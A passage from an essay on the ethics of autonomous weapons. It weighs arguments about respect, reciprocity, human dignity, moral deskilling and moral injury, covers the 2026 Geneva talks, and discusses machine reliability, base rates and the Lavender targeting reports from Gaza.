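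The people most likely to die might not share the convention either. Sparrow discusses a report by Brian Williams that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the Pakistani army's operations, which were far more destructive. He replies that such consent is close to coerced, because the army in effect tells people to accept the drones or face its soldiers. He is right that the villagers' preference gives nobody permission to attack them. But if they would rather face drones that kill 9 farmers than soldiers who kill 45, respect for them is an awkward reason to send the soldiers.

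### A contract between combatants

Skerker and colleagues try to strengthen the objection. They first ask why it is permissible for soldiers to kill one another at all, and answer in several steps.

1. Everyone has a duty to support just institutions that protect other people's rights, including foreign ones. A tourist, for instance, has to obey the local police.
2. In war, soldiers therefore give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules. They get the same permission to attack in return.
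3. A person can give up a right in this way only to someone who is capable of having duties, which requires an understanding of what a human life is worth.
4. A machine has no such understanding, because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die.
5. An officer can't pass his permission on to a machine, just as an accountant who may read a client's papers may not send them to another firm.

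A machine therefore never has permission to kill a soldier. The officer who sends it breaks the contract, and a soldier it wounds can resent the officer in a way that he could not fairly resent an enemy soldier who shot him.

The paper says only that we can model volunteers as having accepted such an agreement, not that recruits actually sign one, and it sets aside the harder case of conscripts. It mainly tries to explain why many people find these weapons grotesque, and it takes no position on whether the objection outweighs the lives that machines might save. One of its authors admits that he doesn't find death by robot more repellent than death at the hands of a terrorist.

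The faults of real soldiers are a weaker objection to the contract than to the argument about right reasons, because the contract requires an attacker to be capable of acting for moral reasons but doesn't require him to do so.

To see whether the contract separates autonomous weapons from accepted ones, we can apply it to several weapons aimed at fighters.

| Weapon | Who or what selects the target? | Does the contract permit it? |
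|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile | The missile officer, who chooses a place | Yes |
| Mine | Nobody, since it kills whoever steps on it | Apparently, because it is only a tool |
| Drone in the village | Software applying the officer's description and threshold | Apparently, for the same reason |
| Future drone that follows the law as well as soldiers do | The machine | No |

The objection to being killed by a machine does not apply to cruise missiles, because the officer who fires one can think about what he is doing, even on a submarine far from his victims. His decision is weighty partly because he knows the enemy could do the same to him and his fellow citizens.

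Skerker and colleagues consider the objection that a weapon is either too simple to be an agent, in which case the officer does the killing, or sophisticated enough to be a moral agent, in which case soldiers could cede their rights to it. They accept the first half of the objection. They reply to the second half that a sophisticated machine might not be a moral agent, because it could follow the law very well just by making fewer factual and practical mistakes, without understanding why the law matters.

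That reply seems sound, but it leads to an odd result. An army would wrong enemy fighters by hunting them with a machine that reliably recognised surrender, but not, at least in this way, by burying mines in their path. The army could even avoid the wrong by making its drones less capable. Mines may be objectionable for other reasons, chiefly the harm they do to civilians, but most soldiers would surely rather face a machine that could recognise their surrender than a mine that couldn't.

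It also isn't clear why the contract must have these terms. A patient can let a surgeon use a robot that decides, within limits, where to cut. She gives her permission to the surgeon, and nobody thinks the robot has to understand the value of her life. Soldiers could likewise give enemy officers permission to use machines that follow the rules. Skerker and colleagues would answer that an officer who uses such a machine doesn't count as targeting anyone, because the machine's own agency intervenes between the officer and the target. But this is close to Sparrow's claim about the robot's agency, which the contract argument was supposed to improve on.

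Joshua Brand (2023), in *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, makes a bolder argument that doesn't depend on the state of the technology. He argues that a civilian who demands that a soldier spare her must accept that he could demand the same of her if their roles were reversed. Machines can never change places with us in this way because they are not concerned with death as we are. When critics object that his reasoning would also condemn cruise missiles and artillery, Brand answers that we could ban autonomous weapons even if other weapons break the same moral law. He adds that giving up long-range weapons would not necessarily make wars deadlier. His position is consistent, but few opponents of autonomous weapons also want to abolish artillery.

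### Nobody to plead with

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, raised the issue of autonomous weapons at the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, as Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation recalls in Mark Leon Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. He thought these weapons offend against human dignity partly because their targets cannot even hope to appeal to the humanity of a person on the other side. Human Rights Watch similarly holds that the weapons could not respect human dignity even if they protected human life adequately.

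One reply, close to Birnbacher's point about terror bombing, is that someone under a bomber has no such hope either. So Heyns's argument either implies that much ordinary warfare is wrong too or applies only where a soldier would have been close enough to notice a plea. The narrower version still covers house searches, checkpoints and the man in the ditch at dusk, who could call out to a sentry.

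A fighter who wants to be spared while he is still fighting is asking for mercy, which soldiers seldom show. If he is surrendering, the law obliges the attacker to stop. In an interview reported in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, warns that a combatant may surrender or be wounded after someone has activated the weapon, and that the weapon may not respond to the change. In that case the drone's camera would record the man's raised hands, but nobody would see them. This is worse than the bomber's case in one respect, because the information that ought to save him has reached the weapon.

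Engineers might solve part of this problem. Sparrow mentions "surrender beacons", which combatants would carry to signal that they had stopped fighting, though an unconscious man could not switch one on. If a drone spared everyone who surrendered, a frightened fighter might be safer surrendering to it than to a soldier who had just lost a friend. He would still have nobody to appeal to, which Heyns would count as a loss, but many people in the fighter's position would accept that for a better chance of living.

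### A ban on weapons aimed at people

Campaigners have concluded from these arguments that no autonomous weapon should target human beings. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons and law, made the case in *Targeting people* (2019). The ICRC has recommended the same prohibition since 2021, along with a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable. It cites ethical concerns and the need to protect civilians and fighters who are hors de combat. Gisel says that such weapons reduce human beings to data, which sensors capture and algorithms analyse. The ICRC would regulate other autonomous weapons rather than ban them, so a warship could keep its missile defences. The drone in the village would be illegal however accurate it was, because its target description describes people.

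The rule fits Sparrow's concession about tanks and submarines better than it fits his argument about respect. A drone that destroys a tank also kills the crew, so if an army owes every enemy a human attacker, it owes the crew one too. The rule makes more sense on practical grounds. Military vehicles are easier to recognise than fighters, and a person on foot is more likely to be a civilian or to be surrendering. A distinction between people and objects is also much easier to write into a treaty than a requirement of respect.

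Supporters point to earlier bans. Stop Killer Robots notes that the treaty against anti-personnel mines already bans one kind of weapon that uses a sensor to attack people. The ICRC says that some of the most effective bans came before armies had widely used the weapon, such as those on certain exploding bullets in 1868 and, later, on blinding lasers.

It may be too late to ban autonomous weapons before they are used. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, Ukraine, two years earlier. But *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, an August 2026 Reuters report published in The Straits Times, said that no one was known to have used fully autonomous weapons against human targets. The two accounts may differ partly over what counts as fully autonomous.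 The Reuters report also mentions that European states have recently left the landmine treaty because of threats from Russia, so even a successful ban can lose members when they feel in danger.

### What happened in Geneva

In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held its Seventh Review Conference. Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Most states supported the idea of a binding protocol by 2028, but the convention makes decisions by consensus, which gives each of its 128 parties a veto.

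Magnus Løvold (2026) describes the last night of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions, and states would only "elaborate" an instrument. They have until 2028 to do so, and they have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The agreement therefore does not commit states to ban any weapons, including those aimed at people.

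Less than two weeks later, on 3 December, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called on states to return urgently to a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. States could agree to a ban outside the convention, as they did with cluster munitions in 2008, but such a treaty would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined it.

Russia and the United States say that existing law is enough. The Romanian channel Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, relaying a Guardian report, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also says that European and NATO states, China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one, so some governments' positions are unclear. In UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, the British minister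 Luke Pollard says that people must remain responsible for the use of force, but that autonomous weapons can reduce the risk to troops and operate where an enemy denies access.

The appeal to existing law is a reasonable answer to someone who worries about the farmer, since the law already forbids attacks on him. It does not answer Sparrow or Skerker and colleagues, who think an army can wrong a fighter it may legally kill. Pollard's point about the risk to troops is more relevant. If sending a machine wrongs an enemy fighter only slightly, a government could reasonably accept that wrong to keep its own soldiers alive, but it would then have little ground to complain when the enemy sent machines to kill them.

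## What happens to soldiers' character when machines do the killing?

An army that sends machines to fight keeps more of its soldiers alive, but those soldiers get less practice deciding when to kill. The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks this could damage their character even if the machines decide well (*The Future of Military Virtue*, 2013).

### Vallor's argument

In outline, she argues as follows.

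1. Soldiers acquire virtues such as courage, integrity and compassion through practice, at first by following people who already have them.
2. The same practice builds moral skill, which includes knowing whom to spare and how much force to use.
3. Autonomous weapons take over the decisions in which soldiers practise.
4. So soldiers lose the skill, and without it even those who mean well cannot reliably act well.

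Vallor calls this loss moral deskilling. Nobody can be virtuous without moral skill, but skill alone is not enough, since a soldier may know that he should hold his fire and shoot anyway.

She thinks moral skill is valuable in itself, and compares it with craftsmanship. Many people would find it sad if nobody could make a chair by hand any more, even if machines made all the chairs we needed, and she thinks losing moral skill would be far worse. She also gives practical reasons for concern. Soldiers who try to live up to an ideal of virtue are more likely to hold back from harming civilians. The ideal helps them live with what they have done, and helps their society welcome them home.

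She argues that giving a person a veto over the machine would not solve the problem, because the supervisor may have only a fraction of a second to use it, or may have hundreds of machines to watch. Even with enough time, he would need to be an expert in the decision he is checking, and people become experts by making a decision many times and learning from their mistakes. A sergeant who spent years on patrol before supervising a drone may understand what the man at the ditch is doing, but in twenty years his successor may have spent his whole career at the screen, without that experience to draw on.

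Vallor accepts that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question. Automatic machine tools devalued machinists' skills, but computers freed many office workers from filing and copying for more demanding work. She offers no measurements of soldiers. An army could test for deskilling by giving autonomous drones to half its companies, chosen at random, and leaving the others on patrol as before. After several years, it would put both groups through the same exercises with the drones switched off. If the drone companies shot more farmers, or missed more of the signs that a man was a farmer, that would be good evidence of deskilling.

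In Iraq, ethics training probably improved soldiers' conduct within months, which suggests that moral habits respond to practice. But soldiers with more combat experience mistreated civilians more, and in the naval simulation that Heller cites, experienced officers were as biased as trainees. If fighting reliably built virtue, we would expect the more experienced to do better. Vallor could rightly answer that practice teaches people only if they have good examples to follow and someone to correct them, but war often provides neither. A soldier who shoots the man at the ditch may never find out who he was. The useful practice that machines take away may therefore be less than she fears, though the surveys measured insults and blows, not skill in deciding when to fire.

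### Sparing soldiers the guilt

The decisions that build a soldier's character can also ruin it. In *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), Jonathan Alexander, a US Navy chaplain, explains how moral injury differs from PTSD. People with PTSD often have flashbacks and startle easily, as if the danger had not passed. Moral injury mainly involves sorrow, regret and shame, and it can destroy a person's religious faith or ability to trust others.

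Erich Riesen, who argues on the Blog of the APA for developing autonomous weapons, thinks armies have a duty to prevent this. He starts from Strawser's principle that nobody should expose soldiers to unnecessary risk of death, and extends it to unnecessary psychological and moral risk. By moral risk he means the risk of becoming guilty of something, which he thinks is bad for a person even without punishment.

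Riesen supports this with the example of an army that can bomb a house containing three important terrorists and three civilians. One commander could decide, or a panel of four military ethicists, three civilians and four commanders could vote in secret. Riesen prefers the panel, even if it is no more likely to decide correctly, because more people would share the blame for a wrong decision. He compares blame to pain, which he thinks becomes disproportionately worse as it grows more intense, so a hundred people with one unit of pain each are better off than one person with a hundred units. If the harm of blame grew with its square, for example, a commander who carried 11 units alone would suffer a harm of 121, while eleven panel members with one unit each would suffer a total of 11.

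Riesen argues that autonomous weapons would spread blame in a similar way. If a drone killed a farmer by mistake, the blame would often fall on the people who designed, tested and regulated it, instead of on a 20-year-old soldier. Riesen claims that opponents of the weapons need reasons that outweigh this one, not that it settles whether to use them.

But blame may not be a fixed amount that people can divide. If eleven people wrongly vote to kill three civilians, each may be as guilty as a lone commander would have been. Riesen is more plausible when he says that sharing responsibility makes people feel less guilty, though he calls this a hunch. But expecting to feel guilty can make people careful. Riesen grants that a drone pilot who feels less responsible might kill more people unjustly, and replies that a machine's behaviour would not change. He is right about the machine, but the officer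 who sets its threshold and the engineers who test it might become less careful.

In 2022 Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar, in *A Taste of Armageddon*, asked whether the armed forces are therefore obliged to replace soldiers with machines. They treat moral injury as a deterioration of character, which just societies are committed to preventing, and they divide the problem into two questions:

- Can autonomous weapons reduce the risk of moral injury, and do they do so more effectively than similar solutions?
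- Is using them for this purpose ethically desirable, or does it have unethical implications that make it unsuitable?

They then compare moral injury and moral deskilling as opposite threats to character, and find that replacing soldiers involves "problematic trade-offs" for cultivating military virtue.

This comparison makes Riesen's benefit harder to measure. Only someone with a conscience can suffer moral injury, so an army whose soldiers had lost their moral skill might also report fewer cases. A soldier who doesn't notice the signs that a man is a farmer won't feel guilty about having ignored them. If moral injury declined after an army bought autonomous drones, its doctors would have to find out whether the soldiers had less to regret or had become worse at recognising it.

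Armies have other ways to reduce moral injury. In *Ethics for Drone Operators*, the military ethicist Peter Olsthoorn cites research which found that soldiers without guidelines for morally difficult situations face more dilemmas, and so run a greater risk of moral injury. The Strategy Bridge's *Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure* proposes that combat units formally study ethics, arguing that understanding when killing is justified is crucial to the wellbeing of those who kill. Neither measure would help a soldier who understood the rules but shot a farmer by mistake. A machine might spare him moral injury, but only if he didn't feel responsible for what it did.

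### Soldiers who work with machines

Alexander thinks soldiers may well feel responsible when machines kill. Most military planners expect people and autonomous weapons to fight in teams, sometimes called centaurs. For example, an infantry squad might send an armed robot ahead of it. Alexander argues that a soldier in such a team may become morally "enmeshed" with the machine, so that he carries the weight of killings he did not choose.

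The philosophical part of Alexander's argument draws on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who thought that a person and a tool act together as a new unit. Latour wrote that when a chimpanzee knocks down a banana with a stick, the chimp plus the stick "reach" it, using a plural verb. Alexander finds the same idea in the Marine Corps creed, in which a Marine promises that he and his rifle will become part of each other.

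He also describes how bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots and sometimes held something like a funeral when an explosion destroyed one. Some asked for repairs instead of replacement parts, to preserve the robot's identity, and in rare cases soldiers risked their lives to protect a robot from attack.

His best argument comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people should not blame the driver, but they would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander. Someone who sends out an autonomous weapon that kills a farmer has even more reason for regret, because he meant the weapon to kill people and accepted some risk that it would choose the wrong ones.

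Attachment to a robot seems less relevant. The bomb disposal robots protected the soldiers who mourned them, and affection for a machine doesn't obviously make anyone feel guilty about what the machine does. An officer is also unlikely to become attached to a drone that destroys itself in its first attack.

Alexander calls his article a theoretical exploration, and the health data he cites come from crews of remotely piloted drones. One study of US Air Force pilots found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft. Other researchers found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. These results count against the idea that distance protects people. But drone crews decide to fire and then watch the result, sometimes after following the target for days. The officer in the village case may never see the man at the ditch.

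If the soldier does see the person killed, perhaps when he reviews the video the next morning, he could suffer both kinds of damage, feeling guilty about a death without having practised the judgement that might have prevented it. Jai Galliott, whom Alexander also cites, suggests that being unable to oversee a killing properly may itself injure a soldier morally. So armies can't assume that soldiers who lose some moral skill will gain some peace of mind, because they may lose both.

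### Virtue without danger

Soldiers who fight through machines also face less danger, and many military virtues developed in response to danger. In *War without virtue?*, Sparrow (2013) asks what happens to four of these virtues in drone operators who still choose their targets, but from another continent.

Courage means overcoming fear, and remote operators in an air-conditioned room don't have to fear injury. They may need moral courage to make life-and-death decisions, but surgeons and ambulance drivers need it too. Loyalty means accepting risks and sacrifices for others, and operators have few to accept. Honour depends partly on what other people, including enemies and local civilians, think of one's conduct, but operators never meet either group. Mercy requires compassion for a particular person, and Sparrow doubts that a screen can convey enough of a person for operators to feel it.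 Operators who keep watching helpless people die may eventually become callous.

Sparrow expects most wars to go on needing soldiers on the ground, which makes the problem serious. Those soldiers will still need the old virtues, but an army used to fighting without risk may have stopped instilling them. He thinks training could preserve these virtues for a while, but that armies find it hard to keep up training that contributes nothing to the way they fight.

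Olsthoorn considers three responses. Armies could teach drone operators different virtues, such as temperance and justice. They could reinterpret the traditional ones, so that courage would mainly mean moral courage and loyalty would mean loyalty to professional principles, not only to comrades. Or they could rely less on virtue and more on rules and counting everyone's welfare equally. He thinks people need some of each. Operators can at least give weight to local civilians' interests without putting themselves in more danger, which soldiers on patrol often can't do.

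He retells a case that shows what moral courage can achieve without physical danger. An acting sergeant was supervising a drone crew for the first time as they watched a Taliban target on a motorbike. Everyone else present thought there was a parcel on the seat behind him, but she insisted it was a child, and she was right. Sparrow says a surgeon might show the same kind of courage, but that hardly reduces its value to the child.

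Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, think Sparrow exaggerates the problem. They point out that courage in war was never only about physical danger, and quote Norman Dixon, a psychologist and Second World War veteran, who thought most men feared disgrace more than death. Armies also teach loyalty to the regiment and the state, which doesn't require comrades to be physically close.

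They answer Sparrow's doubts about mercy with the surrender of Ruslan Anitin, a Russian conscript, in 2023. Ukrainian drone pilots had hunted him along his trench when he came out, raised his hands and pleaded with them. The pilots feared a trap but held back while their officers conferred, then used a drone to guide him to Ukrainian lines. One pilot said, "I still felt sorry for him."

This is good evidence that people can feel compassion through a screen. It is weaker evidence about mercy, because a man who is genuinely surrendering has a right to be spared. It also doesn't show that virtue survives without danger, because Ukrainian pilots work close enough to the front to be in almost constant danger, as Rebera and Wood note. The acting sergeant is a better example of virtue surviving in safety.

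Rebera and Wood mainly oppose a proposal, which they attribute to Neil Renic and Marcus Schulzke, to let rules largely replace virtue for soldiers who fight without risk. Schulzke argues that rules make soldiers' conduct more uniform and easier to check. Soldiers under fire may not have time to work out how a complicated rule applies, but operators in a safe room usually do.

Rebera and Wood agree that operators have more time to think, and that armies should therefore expect better decisions from them. But they deny that this favours rules over virtue. In easy cases, virtue and rules give equally clear answers, while in hard ones people need practical wisdom to interpret the rule. They argue that we have reason to distrust a rule that gives a definite answer where a wise person would hesitate. The drone's threshold is such a rule. An image that scores 94% is above it, so the drone attacks,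 though a wise sergeant might want another minute to watch what the man does with the sluice board.

Soldiers still shouldn't be free to reconsider every rule. Olsthoorn gives the ban on torture as an example of a rule that armies rightly don't leave to individual judgement, however virtuous the individual. Fixed rules help most when people are tempted to make exceptions for themselves, and least when the facts are unclear.

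According to Rebera and Wood, soldiers who work with AI will also need intellectual virtues. Soldiers have to know where the software is better than they are and where it isn't, and resist trusting its output more than a subordinate's word. The acting sergeant's crew would have needed the same virtue if a program had labelled the child as a parcel. For older virtues such as courage and mercy, Rebera and Wood think armies mainly need new stories like Anitin's, which show how those virtues apply in modern war. *Robotic Virtue, Military Ethics Education, and the Need for Proper Storytellers* (Syse and Cook, 2023) also lists prudence and good storytelling among the virtues that an army with AI needs.

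The acting sergeant and the Ukrainian pilots show that soldiers can remain virtuous when they fight from a distance, but in both cases people were watching the target and could still stop the attack. Nobody was watching the man at the ditch. The officer could exercise practical wisdom in choosing the threshold and the search area, but those choices would give him no practice in looking at a particular person and deciding what to do.

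### Who pays for the practice?

Soldiers can get that practice only if an army leaves some lethal decisions to them, and they will make some of those decisions badly. If unmanned weapons save the lives of soldiers and civilians, Sparrow writes, one might well say "so much the worse for the virtues!" He thinks this has some force, but warns that warrior codes have long restrained young men with terrible weapons, and that nobody knows what would replace them. Olsthoorn similarly objects to endangering others for the sake of a soldier's honour. A pilot who flies low to share the danger may show more honour than a drone operator, but may also put the people below at greater risk.

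Suppose that in the village example drones could handle 10,000 encounters, but the army gives 1,000 of them to soldiers to keep them in practice. At the earlier rates, the soldiers would kill 45 farmers in those encounters, while drones would kill 9, so 36 more farmers would die. Suppose also that the enemy sometimes jams the drones and soldiers have to take over, and that soldiers who had lost their skill would kill 90 farmers per thousand encounters instead of 45. Keeping soldiers in practice would then save more lives than it took only if they had to take over in more than 800 further encounters.

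Soldiers who took over that often would get plenty of practice anyway. So keeping soldiers in practice makes most sense for an army whose drones work reliably for years, until it meets an enemy who can stop them all at once. Sparrow thinks this could happen, because armies have mostly used drones against opponents who could not attack the communications the drones depend on.

Vallor looks for ways to preserve moral skill with less sacrifice. She doubts that training in simulators is morally serious enough to produce real virtue, and prefers to restrict autonomous weapons to situations where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate. But those may include the situations in which soldiers most need to improve. If soldiers kill five times as many farmers as drones do, her rule might assign the village to drones and leave soldiers to practise on easier decisions. She also suggests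 software that could point out morally important details to soldiers, such as the sluice board, and show them afterwards how well their decisions matched their own standards. This avoids the problem because soldiers would still make the decisions, with fewer mistakes if the software worked. But if they still killed more farmers than drones would, the army would have to justify the difference.

Hospitals face a similar problem with trainee surgeons, who have to operate on people before they become good at it. But surgical patients consent, an experienced surgeon can step in, and future patients benefit. The villagers have not agreed to let soldiers practise on them, and nobody can step in once a soldier has fired. More humane soldiers may later benefit some of the villagers, but not the farmers who die in the meantime.

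## How reliable are machines, and which humans should they be compared with?

Keeping soldiers in practice leads to more farmers' deaths only if drones would kill fewer farmers than soldiers would. Nobody has measured whether they would, and each side of the debate tends to compare an ideal version of the fighter it prefers with the real faults of the other fighter.

### Two boys with toy guns

Human Rights Watch imagines children playing with toy guns near a soldier while their mother looks on in fear. The organisation says a human soldier could identify with her fear and recognise the game, but a machine probably could not.

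Heller replied in 2023 by describing the soldier more fully. To spare the boys, the soldier has to see that the mother is afraid, not angry, and that the boys are playing. He then has to infer that they aren't taking part in the fighting, and lower his weapon in time. Heller supposes that this soldier is a terrified new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend die. Heller also supposes that the boys are fifteen, old enough to be dangerous. Such a soldier might well shoot them, and Heller thinks critics overlook soldiers like him because they imagine an idealised one.

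Heller is right that being able to judge well is different from doing it. But the details he adds, which all make the scene harder for the soldier, don't show that a machine would spare the boys. Its camera would show two figures pointing what look like rifles, and it couldn't read the mother's face. Heller himself uses the case to show that a soldier sometimes has to be human to obey the law. Arkin could reply that the machine could risk waiting to see whether the boys fire.

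### The ideal machine

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic turn Heller's charge against him, saying that few critics think soldiers are mostly good and that he is the one comparing flawed people with a machine that has only been promised. They trace his figure of 94.78% for object-recognition accuracy to a company's own material, and his claim that a scanner could detect weapons with nearly 95% certainty to a promotional video for a product that finds concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure is good evidence of how well a machine would identify a man two hundred metres away at dusk.

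Schwarz and Renic add that software still has trouble recognising what people are doing. Bad weather, poor images and changes of viewpoint cause errors. Violence is particularly hard to recognise because researchers have too few recordings of it, the same action can look different from person to person, and different actions can look alike. For example, a farmer clearing a ditch could look like a fighter digging a firing position.

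They also borrow the systems theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. By this standard, we should judge autonomous weapons by how armies use such technology now. Their example is Project Maven, an American program that sifts large amounts of data to nominate targets. A person still approves each target, but may have to approve up to 80 an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each.

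Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, objects to comparing people with machines. Armies mostly combine the two, she says, so their errors are hard to separate. People label the pictures and write the target profiles, and the software then shapes what other people see and choose. She cites the concept of a "forced error", a person's final mistake that earlier steps had made inevitable. For example, an officer might approve an attack on the farmer because the software showed him a cropped picture without the sluice board.

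Bo adds that even if someone could separate the errors, a fair comparison would need statistics on human mistakes in targeting, which are lacking. States also haven't agreed on how many errors would make a weapon unlawful. Research on medicine suggests that people tolerate fewer errors from AI than from other people, so a machine that made as many errors as soldiers might not satisfy the public.

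### Heller's rejoinder

In his 2025 answer, Heller accepts that we should distrust companies' claims, but says his argument never depended on a perfect machine. His test is "strictly relational". A state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of combat only if the weapon can comply with the law there at least as well as soldiers can, and the state has to prove it. He thinks machines may pass this test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but that in close fighting in dense towns they may take decades to pass or never do so.

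Heller replies to Bo that psychologists have learned a good deal about how people decide under pressure, although they can't run experiments that kill people, and that there are extensive statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. Schwarz and Renic had said that error is inherent in AI rather than a defect. Heller answers that this distinction doesn't matter to a civilian who is killed.

He also denies that obeying the law always takes human judgement. Much of IHL depends on what an attacker can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting, and one who wants to surrender hasn't done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Heller thinks soldiers can follow the law largely because it relies on visible signs like these, since people are bad at reading minds. This argument is persuasive for two armies in uniform, but much less so for the village,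 where nobody wears a uniform. Heller accepts that deciding whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting can require human judgement.

Heller claims that evidence could refute his position but not his critics'. This is only partly true, because he predicts that machines will "one day" do better, and a machine's failure in 2035 would not refute that. His relational test is more useful than this prediction because a particular weapon can fail it in a particular setting.

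The two sides also disagree about blame. Heller argues that a soldier who honestly mistakes a car for a tank commits no war crime, so a machine's honest mistakes create no new gap in accountability. Bo answers that nobody has to accept the existing gap. She quotes a description of air strikes after which the analyst blames the commander, the commander blames the intelligence, and everyone feels innocent. By contrast, after some aviation accidents, people blamed the pilot even though automatic systems had taken over much of the flying. An officer who approves a machine's targets could be blamed in a similar way.

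### The same machine in a trench and in a town

To pass Heller's test, a state would have to know how reliable its weapon is. Nathan Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that no single number can describe the reliability of a weapon, even a rifle. A rifle that hardly ever jams in a laboratory may jam more often in a forest and more often still in a sandy desert. The user matters too, because a trained marine regularly clears the sand out. Wood would therefore ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task when particular people use it in a particular place. He would compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones, rather than machines with people.

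A weapon can also work as its designers intended and still attack the wrong thing. Anti-radiation missiles home in on the strongest source of radio waves in their path and generally can't tell a military source from a civilian one. Wood says that if someone fires one where both are present, it will "predictably misbehave", and the fault lies with whoever used it there.

This puts a heavy burden on the user. An officer can allow for a drone's tendency to mistake hoes for rifles only if somebody has noticed it and told him. Wood points out that soldiers and military dogs are opaque too, and can still be very reliable. But a handler may have worked with the same dog for years, while engineers may have replaced the drone's software last week.

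The share of fighters among the people present can affect a system's reliability more than anything else about the setting. Suppose 10,000 people live in a district and 200 of them are fighters. A system that flags 95% of the fighters and only 2% of the civilians will flag 190 fighters and, because there are 9,800 civilians, 196 civilians. It classifies 9,794 people correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise an accuracy of almost 98%, even though more than half of the people it flags are civilians.

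The same system gives very different lists in other places:

| Fighters among 10,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians' share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 2% |
| 200 | 190 | 196 | 51% |
| 20 | 19 | 200 | 91% |

So an army would learn very little about how the system would perform in a town by testing it on a battlefield full of fighters. Base rates matter for soldiers' judgements too, and the naval officers in one of Heller's studies ignored them. But a patrol may look closely at only forty people in a day, while software that searches phone records can examine a whole population. Nearly all of those people are civilians, so even a tiny error rate produces a long list of innocent people.

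### At sea, in the air and in towns

Warships have long carried systems that detect and shoot down incoming missiles. The philosopher Vincent Müller explains in the Greek newspaper To Vima (*Τι είναι τα «δολοφονικά ρομπότ»;*, 2026) that nobody has time to approve each shot, so at most a person can cancel one. A machine doesn't have to be very good to be the better choice here, because a sailor would be too slow. Sparrow's concession about submarines and tanks also applies here, where there are few civilians to hit.

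But civilians fly through war zones too, and adding a person doesn't always make them safer. On the Vincennes, the ship's system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending.

In towns, the people the law protects are the hardest for machines to recognise. Bo reports that many states admit it is still difficult to train a system to recognise the wounded, people who are surrendering, and civilians who have stopped taking part in the fighting. Engineers have to train and test the software on people it should not attack as well as on targets, but Bo says armies don't always do this.

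No army seems to have published a count of its autonomous weapons' correct and mistaken attacks. Individual cases, such as the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, show how such weapons can fail but not how often. Tests could fill part of the gap, but Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, warns that a company that knows the test pictures can tune its software to pass. He recommends hostile audits, using tests the makers haven't seen. He also considers what various safeguards would have changed in eight cases between 1988 and 2025, and concludes that each deals with one class of failure but none is enough alone. He is judging in hindsight, however, and safeguards usually look more effective once people know what went wrong.

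Even an honest test has to be large. To be 95% sure that a drone would attack fewer than one farmer in a thousand, testers would have to show it about 3,000 farmers and see it attack none of them. The result would hold only for farmers like the ones in the test. If the testers filmed them in summer, they would know little about whether the drone would attack farmers in winter coats.

In February 2026, during the AI company Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that today's most advanced AI systems, including Anthropic's own, were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it must be free to use Anthropic's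 model for all lawful purposes.

Neither of them claimed that these models could safely choose targets alone. They disagreed about whether the supplier or the army should decide when the models are ready. Amodei's statement deserves some weight because sellers usually gain by exaggerating what their products can do, although a reputation for caution can also be good for business. He was talking about large general-purpose models, which are very different from the small shape-matching program in an attack drone.

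### The lists in Gaza

The most detailed accounts of AI-assisted targeting in towns come from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine about Lavender, the Israeli program that marked people in Gaza as suspected fighters. The officers reported the 20-second approvals and the 10% error rate, which they said came from checking a sample of the names. In a passage that Bo quotes, one officer used those seconds "just to make sure the Lavender-marked target is male", a check that would not protect a male civilian marked by mistake. Bo adds that regularly changing one's phone number could count, with other signs, towards being classed as a combatant. People in a bombed city may change phones for many innocent reasons.

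The Israeli military denied in April 2024 that it used AI to identify terrorists. It described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict, and outsiders can't tell which is correct without the military's records.

Even if the 10% figure is correct, we would need the error rate of lists that analysts drew up without the program to know whether it did worse than people would have done. Heller agrees that the reports are a cause for concern, but says that a program that helped analysts identify lawful targets more accurately would be desirable.

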